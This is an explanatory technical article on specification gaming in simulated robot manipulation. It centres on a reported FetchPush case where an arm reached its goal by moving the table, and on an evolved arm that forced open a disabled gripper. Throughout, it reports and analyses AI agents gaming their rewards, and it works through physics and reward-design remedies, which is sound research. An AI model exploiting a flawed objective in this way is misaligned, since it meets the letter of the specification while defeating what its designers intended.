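# Robot arms that moved the table or forced a disabled gripper open in simulated manipulation

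## How a simulated manipulation task is built and scored

In a case reported in 2018, a simulated robot arm trained to slide a block to a target position on a table got it there by moving the table. The task was FetchPush, one of OpenAI's public training environments. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes another case, in which researchers disabled a simulated arm's gripper and then ran an evolutionary search for ways to move a box. The search found movements that forced the fingers open by impact, and the arm grasped the box.

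Both arms were simulated. The scene's code determines whether a table can slide or a disabled finger can give way, and the scoring rules determine whether training favours either outcome.

### What the simulator computes

FetchPush runs on MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that takes the state of a mechanical scene and computes its state a moment later. *Overview*, the introductory chapter of MuJoCo's manual, describes the parts that make up a scene. A body has a mass and a resistance to turning, but no shape of its own. The engine detects collisions and draws the scene using boxes, cylinders or meshes attached to the body. A joint lets a body move in certain ways relative to its parent, the body it is attached to. A hinge lets a forearm swing about an elbow, a slide lets a finger move along a line, and a ball joint lets a shoulder turn any way. A free joint lets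 an object go anywhere and turn any way, which gives it six independent motions, or degrees of freedom.

An actuator is a simulated motor that applies force at a joint, usually up to a limit. It receives a control number $u$ and converts it into a force $p$. For the common type, MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter gives the rule

$$p = a u + b_0 + b_1 l + b_2 \dot{l}$$

where $l$ is the position of the joint, $\dot{l}$ its speed, and the other letters are constants that the designer picks. With $a = k$, $b_1 = -k$ and the rest at zero, the rule becomes $p = k(u - l)$. That is a motor that behaves like a spring: it pulls the joint towards position $u$, and pulls harder the further away the joint is.

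At every step, the engine finds contacts by checking which shapes touch or overlap. At each contact it computes a force that pushes the two surfaces apart and, usually, a friction force that opposes sliding. In the simplest case, friction can't exceed the pushing force times a coefficient $\mu$. If $\mu = 0.5$, a fingertip that presses on a surface with 10 newtons can drag it sideways with up to 5 newtons before slipping. The same rule applies to the top of a block and the top of a table. Contacts in MuJoCo are slightly soft, so surfaces can sink into each other a little, and an object under a steady sideways load creeps even when friction should be enough to hold it.

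A single step then runs roughly as follows. From the joint positions the engine works out where every body is, and lists the contacts. It adds up springs, damping, gravity and the actuator forces, and computes the acceleration that these would cause on their own. It solves for the contact forces, corrects the accelerations, and moves everything forward by a short interval. The equation behind all this is

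$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

$M$ contains the inertias and $\dot{v}$ the accelerations. $c$ combines gravity and the effects of rotation. $\tau$ is the force from actuators and other applied sources, and $f$ is the force from contacts and other constraints, which $J^{T}$ converts into forces along the joints. The equation has one row for each degree of freedom in the scene. An object with no degrees of freedom has no row, so no force can accelerate it.

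In FetchPush, each simulation step covers 0.002 seconds. The engine repeats each of the arm's actions for 20 steps, so the arm takes 25 actions per simulated second, according to *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz et al., 2018), the technical report that introduced the task. An attempt lasts 50 actions by default, or two simulated seconds.

### Static and dynamic bodies

A static body in a simulation cannot move, whatever force acts on it, while a dynamic body moves when forces act on it. The MuJoCo engine welds a body without joints to its parent, so a body is static if neither it nor any of its parents, up to the world, has a joint. In engines written for games, a body commonly moves freely until a joint constrains it. If nobody specifies how a table can move, it therefore stays fixed in MuJoCo but may slide in one of these game engines.

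A static body and a dynamic one can look the same in a picture. The first example in MuJoCo's manual is a file of about ten lines that describes a red plane with a green box above it. The box has a free joint, so it falls when the simulation starts. Deleting the line that declares the joint leaves the opening picture unchanged, because other lines set shape and colour, but the box then stays in the air. MuJoCo's viewer can draw the joints and lets a user push an object and watch the response, neither of which is possible with an ordinary still or video. People who know tables from kitchens and laboratories will assume that a dynamic table is fixed if nothing has pushed it yet.

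Some parts, such as a finger that a motor holds shut, fall between the two kinds of body because they could move if nothing held them in place.

### Coordinate frames

A position is always a position relative to something. Take the corner of a room as the origin of the world frame, that is, of coordinates measured from a point fixed in the simulated world. One corner of a table stands 2.0 metres along the wall, and a block lies on the table 0.3 metres further along. In the world frame the block is at 2.3. In the table frame, whose origin is the table's corner and moves with it, the block is at 0.3. As long as the table does not turn,

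$$x_{\text{world}} = x_{\text{table's corner}} + x_{\text{block, from the corner}}$$

(If it turns, the last term needs a rotation as well.)

The block starts at 2.3 metres in the world frame and 0.3 metres in the table frame. If the arm pushes it 0.2 metres across a stationary table, its coordinates become 2.5 and 0.5. If the arm instead slides the table 0.2 metres with the block riding on top, they become 2.5 and 0.3. If the arm jerks the table the same distance so fast that the block stays where it was in the room, they become 2.3 and 0.1. A scoring rule that uses only world coordinates can't distinguish the first case from the second.

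MuJoCo stores each body's position relative to its parent and computes world positions from that at every step. FetchPush reports the world positions. Farama's *Push*, the documentation for the current version of the task, lists the positions of the gripper and the block in global coordinates.

### Goals and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent repeatedly receives an observation, outputs an action, and receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. In FetchPush, the observation is 25 numbers about the gripper and the block, with none about the table. The action is four numbers. Three set a small displacement of the gripper in each of three directions. The fourth is a command to open or close the fingers, but it has no effect because the task keeps them locked.

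For each attempt, Farama's environment places the target at random within 15 centimetres of the gripper's starting position along each horizontal direction. A policy that had memorised one target would be useless for the next, so the environment supplies the target as an additional input, and the agent learns to act on both the observation and the goal. Plappert and colleagues call the block's intended position the desired goal and its actual position the achieved goal. Their environments also let the training algorithm recompute the reward for a different goal. Hindsight experience replay (HER) depends on this because it relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching the position the block actually reached.

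FetchPush offers two forms of reward. The sparse reward is 0 if the achieved goal is within 5 centimetres of the desired goal and −1 otherwise. The dense reward is the negative of the distance between them in metres. A block 20 centimetres from its target earns −1 under the sparse rule and −0.20 under the dense rule. At 6 centimetres it earns −1 and −0.06, and at 4 centimetres it earns 0 and −0.04. Under the sparse rule, a 50-step attempt that never succeeds totals −50, and one that spends 30 steps outside the tolerance and 20 inside it totals −30. Other packages vary the formula slightly. The push task in UniROS, a robot-learning package, adds a bonus to the dense reward when the cube reaches its target, and its documentation specifies that the achieved and desired goals use the same coordinate frame.

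Plappert and colleagues compared dense and sparse rewards using DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, with five random seeds and, for the push task, 4.75 million actions per run. Without HER, learning was typically easier with dense rewards, which register every centimetre of progress. With HER the order reversed, and HER with sparse rewards did best of all. Plappert and colleagues suggest two reasons. A network that predicts future reward has less to learn if it only has to separate success from failure. A dense reward also pushes the policy towards shortening the distance at once, when a detour might work better. A sparse reward leaves the route open, so any sequence of events that ends with the two positions within 5 centimetres of each other scores as a success.

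The gripper experiment used evolution instead of reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm copies controllers with random changes and keeps some of the copies for the next round. In most engineering uses, the choice of which copies to keep depends on a fitness function, which Lehman and colleagues describe as a metric that reflects what the researcher wants to evolve. The fitness function serves the same purpose as a reward in reinforcement learning and can go wrong in the same ways.

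### Specification gaming and what a designer can get wrong

The results are usually called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (2020), a post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues for the AI laboratory DeepMind, defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In the post, the specification includes the choice of training environment as well as the reward, so a scene file with the wrong joint is as much a part of it as a badly chosen formula.

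Their main example is an error in the reward for a simulated arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over, which put that face on top. A real arm with real bricks could have earned the same reward in the same way, so the simulated physics was not at fault. The remedy is to specify the result more fully, for instance by requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the block line up with the blue one.

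A designer can also get the physical model wrong. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A better description of walking would not have fixed the cause, which was that the simulator allowed a motion the designer had assumed was impossible. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in such cases is "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. The designer reasons about a simplified version of the scene, which leaves out possibilities that exist in the program. Sometimes the designer makes the mistaken assumption explicitly, but more often, they suggest, the detail never occurred to anyone.

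Even when the reward and the physics both work as the designer intended, a limit on how the robot may do the task can go unstated because it seems too obvious to mention. Designers do write down some of these limits. In DexSuite's *Push*, a similar task from another package, the goal is to move the cube to its marker "while keeping it on the table". In FetchPush, the designers wanted the robot to push and not grasp, so they built that limit into the physical model by locking the fingers.

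This division partly overlaps with the three challenges that Krakovna and colleagues close with: capturing the human concept of a task in a reward, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain, and preventing reward tampering, in which an agent alters the stored reward itself. The first two correspond to errors in the reward and in the physical model. Neither arm tampered with its reward, since both acted only on objects in the scene. Their list has no separate entry for an unstated limit, which would probably fall under assumptions about the domain. It deserves separate treatment here because the remedy differs. The designer has to decide what to forbid before anyone can correct a formula or a scene.

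Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes partly along the same lines, with one category for misspecified fitness functions and another for runs that exploited unknown bugs. They also have a category for results that exceeded the experimenter's expectations, a useful reminder that a surprise need not be an error. Krakovna and colleagues also allow for this. They place the flipped block and the Go program AlphaGo's celebrated Move 37 at opposite ends of one spectrum, and concede that they have no objective way to tell undesirable solutions from desirable ones.

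The arm's behaviour therefore does not always show which error a designer made. Suppose a table slides because the designer gave it a joint. If the designer meant the table to be bolted down, the physical model is wrong. If the designer wanted a movable table but assumed the arm would leave it alone, the model is right, and the error was failing to state that limit. A video of the arm would look the same in both cases.

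## The arm that moved the table

### The record

The case comes from one row of *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public spreadsheet kept by Victoria Krakovna, the first author of the DeepMind post on the subject. The row describes a robotic arm that trained with hindsight experience replay to slide a block to a target on a table, and that "achieves the goal by moving the table itself". It attributes the observation to "Chopra, 2018" and credits Matthew Rahtz with contributing the example. It lists the original source as issue 920, a user's public problem report, in the GitHub repository of OpenAI Gym, the library through which OpenAI distributed its training environments. It gives FetchPush-v0 as the subject of the issue.

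Rahtz or Krakovna, rather than Chopra, probably wrote the description in the block row. It has no quotation marks, while several other rows, including one about an agent that found an unexplained bug in the Atari game Q*bert, quote a researcher's own account. The case therefore rests on a one-sentence, second-hand summary of a user's report.

That sentence omits nearly everything an engineer would ask about, including the reward setting, the length of training, how often the arm moved the table, whether Chopra had altered the scene beforehand, and whether the maintainers replied or fixed anything. The video cell is empty, while the row about the disabled gripper links to both a video and a published paper. The row does include a person's name, an environment with its version number, and a public place where the report was made. Those details make it unlikely that somebody invented the case,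 but they don't clarify what "moving" means.

The 25 numbers that the policy receives include nothing about the table, so Chopra must have noticed that it moved by watching the rendered scene or reading the table's position from the simulator. A log of rewards and success rates would look the same whether the arm had learned to push the block to the target or had moved it there by sliding the table.

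The same catalogue lists an agent that played a pinball video game and nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch, without setting off the tilt penalty. The game's designers expected players to move the table, so they provided a nudge and a penalty for overusing it. FetchPush has no command for moving the table, so if the arm did move it, it must have done so by contact.

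### The task

OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* announced the release of eight simulated robotics environments: four Fetch robot tasks and four that used a simulated human-like hand. The release also included an implementation of hindsight experience replay, so Chopra could have obtained both the task and the training method from it and run them together unmodified. The catalogue doesn't show whether Chopra did so.

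Fetch is a real robot with a wheeled base, a seven-jointed arm and a two-fingered gripper. In simulation, the policy outputs small displacements of the gripper, and the simulator calculates how the joints must turn to produce them. The fingers stay locked, so the arm can't grasp the block.

Farama's documentation gives the layout in metres. The robot's base is at $x = 0.405$, $y = 0.48$. The gripper starts at $x = 1.3419$, $y = 0.7491$, a little under a metre from the base horizontally, at a height of 0.555. The block's centre is at a height of 0.42, so the gripper starts 13.5 centimetres above it. For each attempt, the environment places the block at random within 15 centimetres of the gripper along each horizontal axis, but at least 10 centimetres away from it overall. The target has the same range along each axis, so the block and target can be up to 30 centimetres apart along each axis,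 or about 42 centimetres diagonally. The attempt doesn't end when the block reaches the target, and the policy has to keep it there until time runs out.

Plappert and colleagues describe the behaviour learned in OpenAI's own runs as "usually a mixture of pushing and rolling". They don't list moving the table, although "usually" leaves room for other behaviour. Their measurements would not have revealed it either. After each of 50 rounds of training, they ran ten test attempts on every worker process and recorded the fraction that succeeded, regardless of how the block reached its target.

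The catalogue almost certainly uses the verb "slide" in its everyday sense of moving something along a surface, not as a reference to the FetchSlide environment. The catalogue row names FetchPush-v0 as the environment, and the object is a block. Farama Foundation's *Fetch* lists pushing and sliding as separate tasks, and its *Slide* describes FetchSlide as a task in which the arm hits a puck across a long, low-friction table towards a target outside the robot's reach.

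### From v0 to v4

The issue concerned version 0 of FetchPush, but the published documentation describes later versions. The documentation's relevance to Chopra's table depends on what changed in between.

Farama's version history for the task starts at v1 and notes only that this version depends on mujoco_py, an unmaintained Python interface to the MuJoCo engine. The change from v0 to v1 is the obvious place to look for a response to a report about v0, but the history doesn't describe v0 or explain the change. A maintainer may have renumbered the environment because of Chopra's table, another fault, or several changes at once.

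The Farama Foundation, a non-profit organisation that maintains open-source reinforcement learning software, later took over the robotics environments. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gymnasium-robotics*, a copy of the package's release notes, records the migration out of OpenAI Gym and the new versions that followed. FetchPush-v2 arrived with release 1.0.0 and runs on the Python interface maintained by MuJoCo's developers. The package's developers checked the new versions against the old ones by training the same algorithm, combined with hindsight experience replay, on both with identical settings. This check is good for detecting changes in how hard a task is to learn, but it can easily miss a change in how a policy solves the task, because success rates could be much the same whether the table slid in both versions or in only one.

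Version 3 fixed a bug in the reset command, which should return everything in the simulation to a proper starting state between attempts but had failed to restore some of the internal state. The fix came in release 1.3.0, dated 8 October 2024 in Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*. Release 1.3.2 added version 4 because the state after a reset still didn't match the documented state. Version 4 is the latest listed in Farama's history of the task, although the code examples on the same page still create version 3.

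Nothing in the release notes supports a connection between the reset fault and the moving table, and none of the notes on the Fetch environments mentions a table that moves. If a table had slid during one attempt, a failed reset would have left it out of place for the next. But release 1.3.0 made the same kind of repair to HandReach, a task in which a simulated hand only has to bring its fingertips to given positions, with no object to manipulate. That suggests the fault was in code the environments shared, rather than in one scene's furniture.

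Farama's documentation also needs to be used with some care, even as evidence about the current version. One passage restricts the target to the top of the table, while another allows it in mid-air but then gives a height that puts it on the table. According to the Farama Foundation, the description of the observation also misstated how the environment calculates the block's position relative to the gripper until release 1.2.4. These small errors are a reason not to assume that a description of the present scene also fits the 2018 one.

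### How the table could have moved

The v0 scene file would quickly answer the question if one checked it for a joint in the entry for the table, or for anything the table is attached to, and then compared the file with later versions. Farama's documentation doesn't reproduce the scene file for any version, and that comparison has not yet been made. Without it, one can still test how well each possible explanation fits the catalogue's sentence and how the engine works.

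The simplest explanation is that the table had a joint. In *body interaction*, a short example program for mujoco_py, the "robot" is a red ball that slides along two horizontal axes. The ball can push a cylinder that has two horizontal slide joints, but it can't move a box that has none. Adding two lines to the file, one for each joint, would make the box as movable as the cylinder. A table in FetchPush with the same two joints would slide around while staying level.

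How easily the arm could move such a table depends on the kind of joint. Suppose the table has a free joint and simply stands on the floor, with mass $m$ and a friction coefficient $\mu_f$ between its underside and the floor. A sideways push moves it once the push exceeds $\mu_f m g$. For a table of 20 kilograms with $\mu_f = 0.5$ that is about 98 newtons. (These are illustrative values, not FetchPush's.) Dragging it from above is harder. If the gripper presses down on the tabletop with force $N$, and the coefficient between fingertip and table is $\mu_g$, it can pull sideways with at most $\mu_g N$. Pressing down also increases the resistance from the floor, to $\mu_f (mg + N)$. The table moves only if

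$$(\mu_g - \mu_f)\,N > \mu_f m g$$

If the fingertip grips the table no better than the floor does, the left side is zero or negative, and the arm can't drag the table however hard it presses down. It would have to push against the table's edge instead. If the table is mounted on two horizontal slide joints and doesn't touch the floor, only its inertia and any damping the designer gave the joints resist the motion, and a light, steady pull from above would be enough to move it.

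The block would also have to stay on the table. Only friction carries it along, and friction can accelerate it at no more than $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is now the coefficient between block and table. At $\mu = 0.5$ the limit is 4.9 metres per second squared. If the table has to travel 25 centimetres and the arm uses the full two seconds of an attempt, speeding the table up for one second and slowing it down for the other, the acceleration is only 0.25 metres per second squared. Moving the table that far in half a second would require 4 metres per second squared, which is still below the limit. A movable table could therefore carry the block to the target without delicate control, so a training algorithm could plausibly find this method by chance.

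Another possibility is that the robot's base moved and the table only seemed to. This is plausible because the real Fetch drives on wheels, and the way the simulated gripper moves lends the idea some support. In *Allowing Base Motion with Mocap Weld-Constrained Arms*, a question on MuJoCo's discussion forum, an engineer describes building a two-armed mobile robot modelled on FetchEnv, the code behind the Fetch tasks. The program directly sets the position of a marker, called a mocap body, and a constraint called a weld pulls the gripper towards it. When the engineer drove the base, the arms stayed pinned in place instead of moving with it. Farama's documentation also lists a mocap body as the target of the three displacement commands.

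In such a simulation, a base that was free to slide could drift while the gripper stayed where the policy had sent it. The table would then appear to slide in the opposite direction when seen from a camera that moved with the base. According to Farama's documentation, the base is always fixed, but that describes the current scene and may not apply to v0.

Under this explanation, the table never moved in the world, so it can't have carried the block. FetchPush scores the block's position in world coordinates, so the arm would have had to push the block across the table in the ordinary way, and somebody would have had to misread the picture. That could have happened, and a second-hand summary could have repeated the mistake. But accepting this explanation means rejecting the only thing the catalogue reports about how the arm succeeded, and nothing else in the record gives a reason to reject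 it.

The remaining explanation is that contact forces were strong enough to move a table that was meant to be static. The weld makes such large forces more plausible. An ordinary simulated motor usually has a force limit, but a constraint pulls this gripper, and the engine computes the constraint's force from how far the gripper lags behind its marker. If the policy keeps moving the marker down into the tabletop, the gripper may press on the table much harder than a real Fetch arm could.

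The arm can't move a table that is static in the engine's sense, however hard it presses. The gripper stops or sinks slightly into the surface, or the block shoots out from under it. If contact forces shifted the table, the designer must have held it in place by some weaker means, such as a very large mass, heavy damping on a joint, or a weld to the floor that gives a little under load. In each case the table has a joint, without which it couldn't move at all. A large force would explain only how the arm overcame the resistance.

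If the catalogue's sentence is literally true, the table in the scene Chopra ran, or something it was attached to, almost certainly had a joint. The only obvious alternative is code that set the table's position directly, which the documented gripper commands do not do. This inference depends on a single word in a summary and applies only to Chopra's copy of the scene. It does not establish that the FetchPush-v0 OpenAI distributed had a movable table, since people who report issues have often edited the files first. It also does not show whether anyone meant the table to be movable.

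## Why moving the table earned the reward

A table that can slide gives an arm the means to carry the block, but training reinforces carrying only if it raises the reward. FetchPush computes its reward from two positions. With $b$ for the block's centre and $g$ for the target, both in metres, the sparse and dense versions are

$$
r_{\text{sparse}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \lVert b - g \rVert < 0.05 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
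\qquad\qquad
r_{\text{dense}} = -\lVert b - g \rVert
$$

The table's position appears in neither formula, so sliding the table can affect the reward only by changing $b$ or $g$. Sliding the table changes $b$ if the block moves with it. If $g$ also changed by the same amount, the distance would stay the same and the arm would gain nothing.

### What the target is fixed to

The block's position is given in world coordinates. According to Farama's documentation, the achieved goal and the global coordinates in the observation both come from object0, a marker on the block. Google Research's (2024) code for loading the Fetch tasks checks that the two are equal.

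The target is also a position in world coordinates. The environment sets it by adding a random offset to the gripper's starting position, without using the table's position. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced HER on close forerunners of the Fetch tasks, and in its formal set-up the goal stays the same for the whole attempt.

The viewer shows the target as a small ball at a marker called target0. Farama's documentation doesn't specify which body the marker belongs to. The reward probably doesn't take the target's position from the marker, so it shouldn't matter if the marker is on the table and moves with it. *custom env*, a user's script that modifies the Fetch tasks, writes each new target to both the environment's stored goal and the marker, which would hardly be necessary if the environment derived the goal from the marker. One user's script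 for a recent version is weak evidence, but it fits the documented way of choosing targets. What Chopra's copy did in 2018 remains an inference.

Whether moving the table earns the reward depends on which of the target's coordinates stay constant as the table moves. The world frame itself is not the problem, because the distance between two points at a given moment is the same from any origin. Below, a "world-frame reward" is one whose target keeps its world coordinates, and a "table-frame reward" is one whose target keeps its table coordinates. Choosing the wrong reference point can spoil other rewards too, as it did with the flipped Lego block in a stacking task by Popov and colleagues (2017).

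### A block 10 centimetres short

Suppose the table's corner is at 2.00 metres, the block at 2.30 and the target at 2.40. The arm drags the table 8 centimetres towards the target, slowly enough that the block moves with it. The corner is now at 2.08 and the block at 2.38.

Under a world-frame reward, the target is still at 2.40 after the drag. The block is now 2 centimetres from the target, well within the tolerance, so the sparse reward rises from −1 to 0. Under a table-frame reward, the target is still 0.40 metres from the table's corner and the block is still 0.30 metres from that corner. The block is therefore still 10 centimetres short of the target, and the reward stays at −1.

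Under the world-frame rule, dragging the table more than 5 but less than 15 centimetres would have succeeded. The dense reward has no threshold, so dragging the table one centimetre towards the target raises the reward as much as pushing the block the same distance.

Dragging the table could also be easier than pushing the block. An arm pushing a block has to reach the side facing away from the target and keep pressing near the middle of that side, or the block turns and slips past the gripper. If the table slides freely, the arm can instead press down almost anywhere on the tabletop and move in the direction of the target. The policy doesn't need the table's position either, since it receives the coordinates of the block and the target and can keep dragging until they match. Each step outside the tolerance loses 1 point, so a method that gets the block to the target ten steps sooner scores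 10 points more per attempt, even if both methods always succeed. The size of this advantage in Chopra's scene, if there was one, depends on how easily that table moved.

### A target that moves with the table

To measure the reward in the table's frame, a designer can keep the formula and change its inputs. If $t$ is the table's position, the achieved goal becomes $b - t$ (with a rotation if the table turns), and the environment sets the desired goal in the same coordinates. The observation also has to change, because FetchPush's 25 numbers leave out the table, and a policy that receives only those numbers can't compute how far the block is from a target that has moved with the table.

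In some tasks, measuring positions relative to the table takes almost no extra work. UniROS has a push task in which a small arm is mounted on the table, and its documentation gives the cube's default position as (0.25, 0, 0.015) from the robot's base and (0.45, 0, 0.795) in the world frame. If the table moved, the base would move with it, so coordinates measured from the base would behave like table coordinates. Such an arm could hardly drag its own table, because a sideways push on the tabletop produces an equal push in the opposite direction through the base. The Fetch robot doesn't have this restriction because it stands on the floor beside its table.

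When the reward measures the block's position relative to the table, moving the table earns reward only if the block slips. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the block slips if the table accelerates faster than about 4.9 metres per second squared. An arm can therefore move the block forwards along the tabletop by jerking the table backwards.

Suppose the arm pulls the table away from the target's side at 6 metres per second squared for 0.3 seconds and then holds its speed. During the pull the block gains on the tabletop by

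$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\,(6 - 4.905)\,(0.3)^2 \approx 0.049 \text{ m}
$$

At that moment the table is moving at 1.80 metres per second and the block at about 1.47, so the block goes on slipping until friction has removed the difference of 0.33. That adds

$$
\frac{(0.3285)^2}{2 \times 4.905} \approx 0.011 \text{ m}
$$

The block has moved about 6 centimetres towards the target in the table frame, from 10 centimetres short to 4, which counts as a success. In the world frame, it has moved about 33 centimetres in the opposite direction. The arm then has to slow the table gently, because braking harder than 4.9 metres per second squared would make the block slip back.

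The arm might not be able to move that fast. Andrychowicz and colleagues limited each action to a displacement of 5 centimetres along each axis. If the same limit applied in FetchPush, with its 25 actions a second, the commanded speed would be at most 1.25 metres per second along an axis. Two jerks of 0.2 seconds each would stay within that speed and shift the block a total of about 5.4 centimetres, just enough to succeed. A slippery surface makes the manoeuvre easier, since with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a block would begin to slip at an acceleration of about 1 metre per second squared.

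The arm can also return the table after the jerk. If it brakes and returns at 4.5 metres per second squared, the block doesn't slip on the way back, and the whole movement takes about 1.6 seconds, which fits within the two-second attempt. The table ends where it began, and the block ends 6 centimetres closer to the target in both frames. Some factory conveyors move parts this way, with a slow stroke forwards and a quick one back. The arm's movement needs about 75 centimetres of room, although shorter jerks would need less.

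Tilting also works in both frames if the table has a joint that lets it tip. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the block begins to slide once the slope exceeds about 27 degrees. At 30 degrees it would slide slowly enough for the arm to level the table again after the block had moved a few centimetres.

The outcomes for a block that starts 10 centimetres short are:

| What the arm does | Distance left, world-frame reward | Distance left, table-frame reward |
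|---|---|---|
| Pushes the block 8 cm across a stationary table | 2 cm: success | 2 cm: success |
| Carries the block by sliding the table 8 cm | 2 cm: success | 10 cm: failure |
| Jerks the table away, so the block slips 6 cm along it | 43 cm or more: failure | 4 cm: success |
| Makes the same jerk, then returns the table gently | 4 cm: success | 4 cm: success |
| Tilts the table until the block has slid 6 cm, then levels it | 4 cm: success | 4 cm: success |

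Rewarding the block's position relative to the table is still the better choice if the designer cares where the block sits on the table. The arm can carry the block by slowly dragging the table, but making the block slip across the table requires speed, timing and a firm hold on the table. A training algorithm that starts from random movements is therefore less likely to discover slipping than carrying.

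### How hindsight experience replay could reinforce the habit

Chopra's arm trained with HER. The record contains no training data, so what follows is an inference from how the algorithm works, assuming the table slid while the target stayed in place.

HER needs a function $m$ that maps each state to a goal that the state satisfies. For the manipulation tasks, Andrychowicz and colleagues use $m(s) = s_{\text{object}}$, the position of the block. They point out that the goal affects the agent's actions but not the physics. A recorded attempt is therefore equally good evidence of what the same movements would have achieved under another goal.

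Suppose early in training the target is at 2.20 metres and the block is at 2.30. The arm, moving almost at random, presses on the tabletop and drags it 8 centimetres in the wrong direction.

1. The algorithm records every step of the attempt: the state, the action and the state that followed.
2. It stores each step with the original target. The block moves from 2.30 to 2.38 and is never within 5 centimetres of 2.20, so every stored reward is −1.
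3. It applies $m$ to the final state and gets 2.38, where the block ended up.
4. It stores each step a second time, with 2.38 as the target, and recomputes the rewards. Once the block has passed 2.33 metres, they are 0.
5. A network called the critic, which predicts future reward from the state, the action and the goal, trains on random samples of both kinds. It learns that pressing down and dragging takes a block at 2.30 to a target at 2.38.
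6. The policy network shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highly. The next time the target lies on that side of the block, the arm is more likely to drag the table.

In FetchReach, the arm only has to bring its gripper to a point. A script that matthiasplappert posted for version 0 of this task substitutes a goal and recomputes the reward in the same way, so at least one Fetch task supported this in version 0.

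The simplest way to relabel an attempt is to use its last state as the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results by choosing four or eight random later states from the same attempt as goals for each step. Choosing four means that four out of every five stored copies have a substituted goal. With sparse rewards, DDPG solved none of their three manipulation tasks without HER, but solved all of them almost perfectly with it. The effect is clearer in a toy problem where an agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, with a reward of −1 until the whole string matched. A standard algorithm solved strings of up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it.

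An arm learns nothing from relabelling about how to move the block until the block moves. If the gripper never touches it, the substituted goal is the block's starting position, and every step earns 0 whatever the arm did. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' tasks the block is 5 centimetres wide, so random movements will often miss it. If the table slides easily, a random press anywhere on the tabletop moves the block. These presses could give HER useful examples before the arm had learned to find the block, and the policy could settle on carrying the block on the table before it had much experience of pushing it.

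Under a table-frame reward, $m$ returns the block's position relative to the table. In the same attempt, that position stays at 0.30 metres. The substituted goal is 0.30, so every relabelled step earns 0, as it would if the arm had stayed still. The critic gets no evidence that dragging the table changes the block's position on it, and the attempt counts as a failure for a target at 0.40.

A jerk that shifts the block from 0.30 to 0.36 changes the achieved goal, so HER would reinforce jerks and might overestimate how well they work. Plappert and colleagues describe a hypothetical action that sends the agent to a random state and ends the attempt. Relabelling makes that state the goal, so the action looks perfect in hindsight. They hadn't seen this cause trouble in practice. Although the distance a block slips isn't random, it depends strongly on small differences in speed and timing, so values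 learned from relabelled jerks could overstate how precisely the policy can move the block.

The arm could learn this exploit without HER. With a dense reward, an ordinary algorithm would receive more reward as soon as the arm happened to drag the table in the right direction. HER lets the arm learn from drags in every direction, even those that don't bring the block nearer the target.

### Requiring success in both frames

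Making the table static would rule out every result above except the ordinary push. A designer who needs a movable table has to change the reward instead, for example by requiring the block to be within 5 centimetres of both a target fixed in the world and a target fixed to the table. The two targets are in the same place at the start of an attempt and move apart by the distance the table moves.

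This rule excludes carrying alone and a one-way jerk. Carrying can't replace any part of the push, because only movement along the tabletop brings the block closer to the table-fixed target, and the block must still travel more than 5 of its 10 centimetres that way. The rule allows the table to end up almost 10 centimetres out of place, since a block halfway between the two targets can be less than 5 centimetres from each. It also allows tilting and a jerk followed by a gentle return, because both leave the table where it was.

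When the rule is combined with HER, the achieved goal has six numbers, which give the block's position in the world and its position on the table. After the carried attempt, these positions are 2.38 and 0.30 along the direction of motion, a pair that is possible only if the table has moved 8 centimetres. Relabelling would train the policy to reach that pair, although the environment never sets it as a goal. The critic receives all six numbers, so it can distinguish such goals from real ones, but part of the training still goes into learning how to displace the table.

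### Charging for the table's displacement

Another option is to keep the world-frame target and subtract a penalty proportional to how far the table is from its starting place:

$$
r = r_{\text{sparse}} - \lambda d
$$

Here $d$ is the table's displacement in metres and $\lambda$ is the penalty per metre, applied at every step. If the arm can push the block as well as it can carry it by moving the table, even a small $\lambda$ makes pushing the better choice. But early in training the arm can't yet push reliably, so if it doesn't move the table it will probably fail, which carries a penalty of 1 per step. If the block is 10 centimetres short, the arm has to move the table just over 5 centimetres. That is worse than failing only if $0.05\lambda$ is at least 1, so $\lambda$ has to be about 20. If the block is 6 centimetres short, the arm has to move the table only just over 1 centimetre, so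 $\lambda$ would have to be about 100. As the initial gap approaches 5 centimetres, the required $\lambda$ grows without limit. Applying a fixed penalty greater than 1 whenever the table is more than a few millimetres out of place avoids the problem.

The calculation is simpler with dense rewards. Each centimetre of carrying raises the reward by 0.01 and adds a penalty of $0.01\lambda$, so carrying lowers the total whenever $\lambda$ is above 1.

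A severe penalty for moving the table could teach an arm to avoid both the table and the block, because an arm that pushes a block will sometimes touch the table and shift it slightly. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several shaped rewards, which grade progress towards the goal, and none produced a policy that solved any of the tasks. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box at all, which they attribute to the penalty for moving it the wrong way. Plappert and colleagues later got useful results from dense rewards in FetchPush, so such rewards don't always fail.

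The designer also has to decide how to measure the table's displacement. If the penalty depends only on where the table is at the end of an attempt, the arm can jerk the table away and bring it back without penalty. A penalty on the total distance the table travels penalizes that movement heavily, since it covers about 1.5 metres. Either penalty can miss tilting, because if the table tips about a hinge near the point that the code measures, the angle changes a great deal but the measured position hardly changes.

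HER complicates this remedy too, because the table's displacement is part of neither the desired goal nor the achieved one. In Farama Foundation's current package, the reward function takes a third input for extra information. According to Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API*, this input can hold simulation data that the reward needs and that doesn't depend on the goal, so the displacement at each step would go there. If a programmer penalized displacement in the original reward but left the penalty out when recomputing the reward for substituted goals, the stored examples would contradict each other. With four substituted goals per step, four out of five copies would show no penalty for moving the table.

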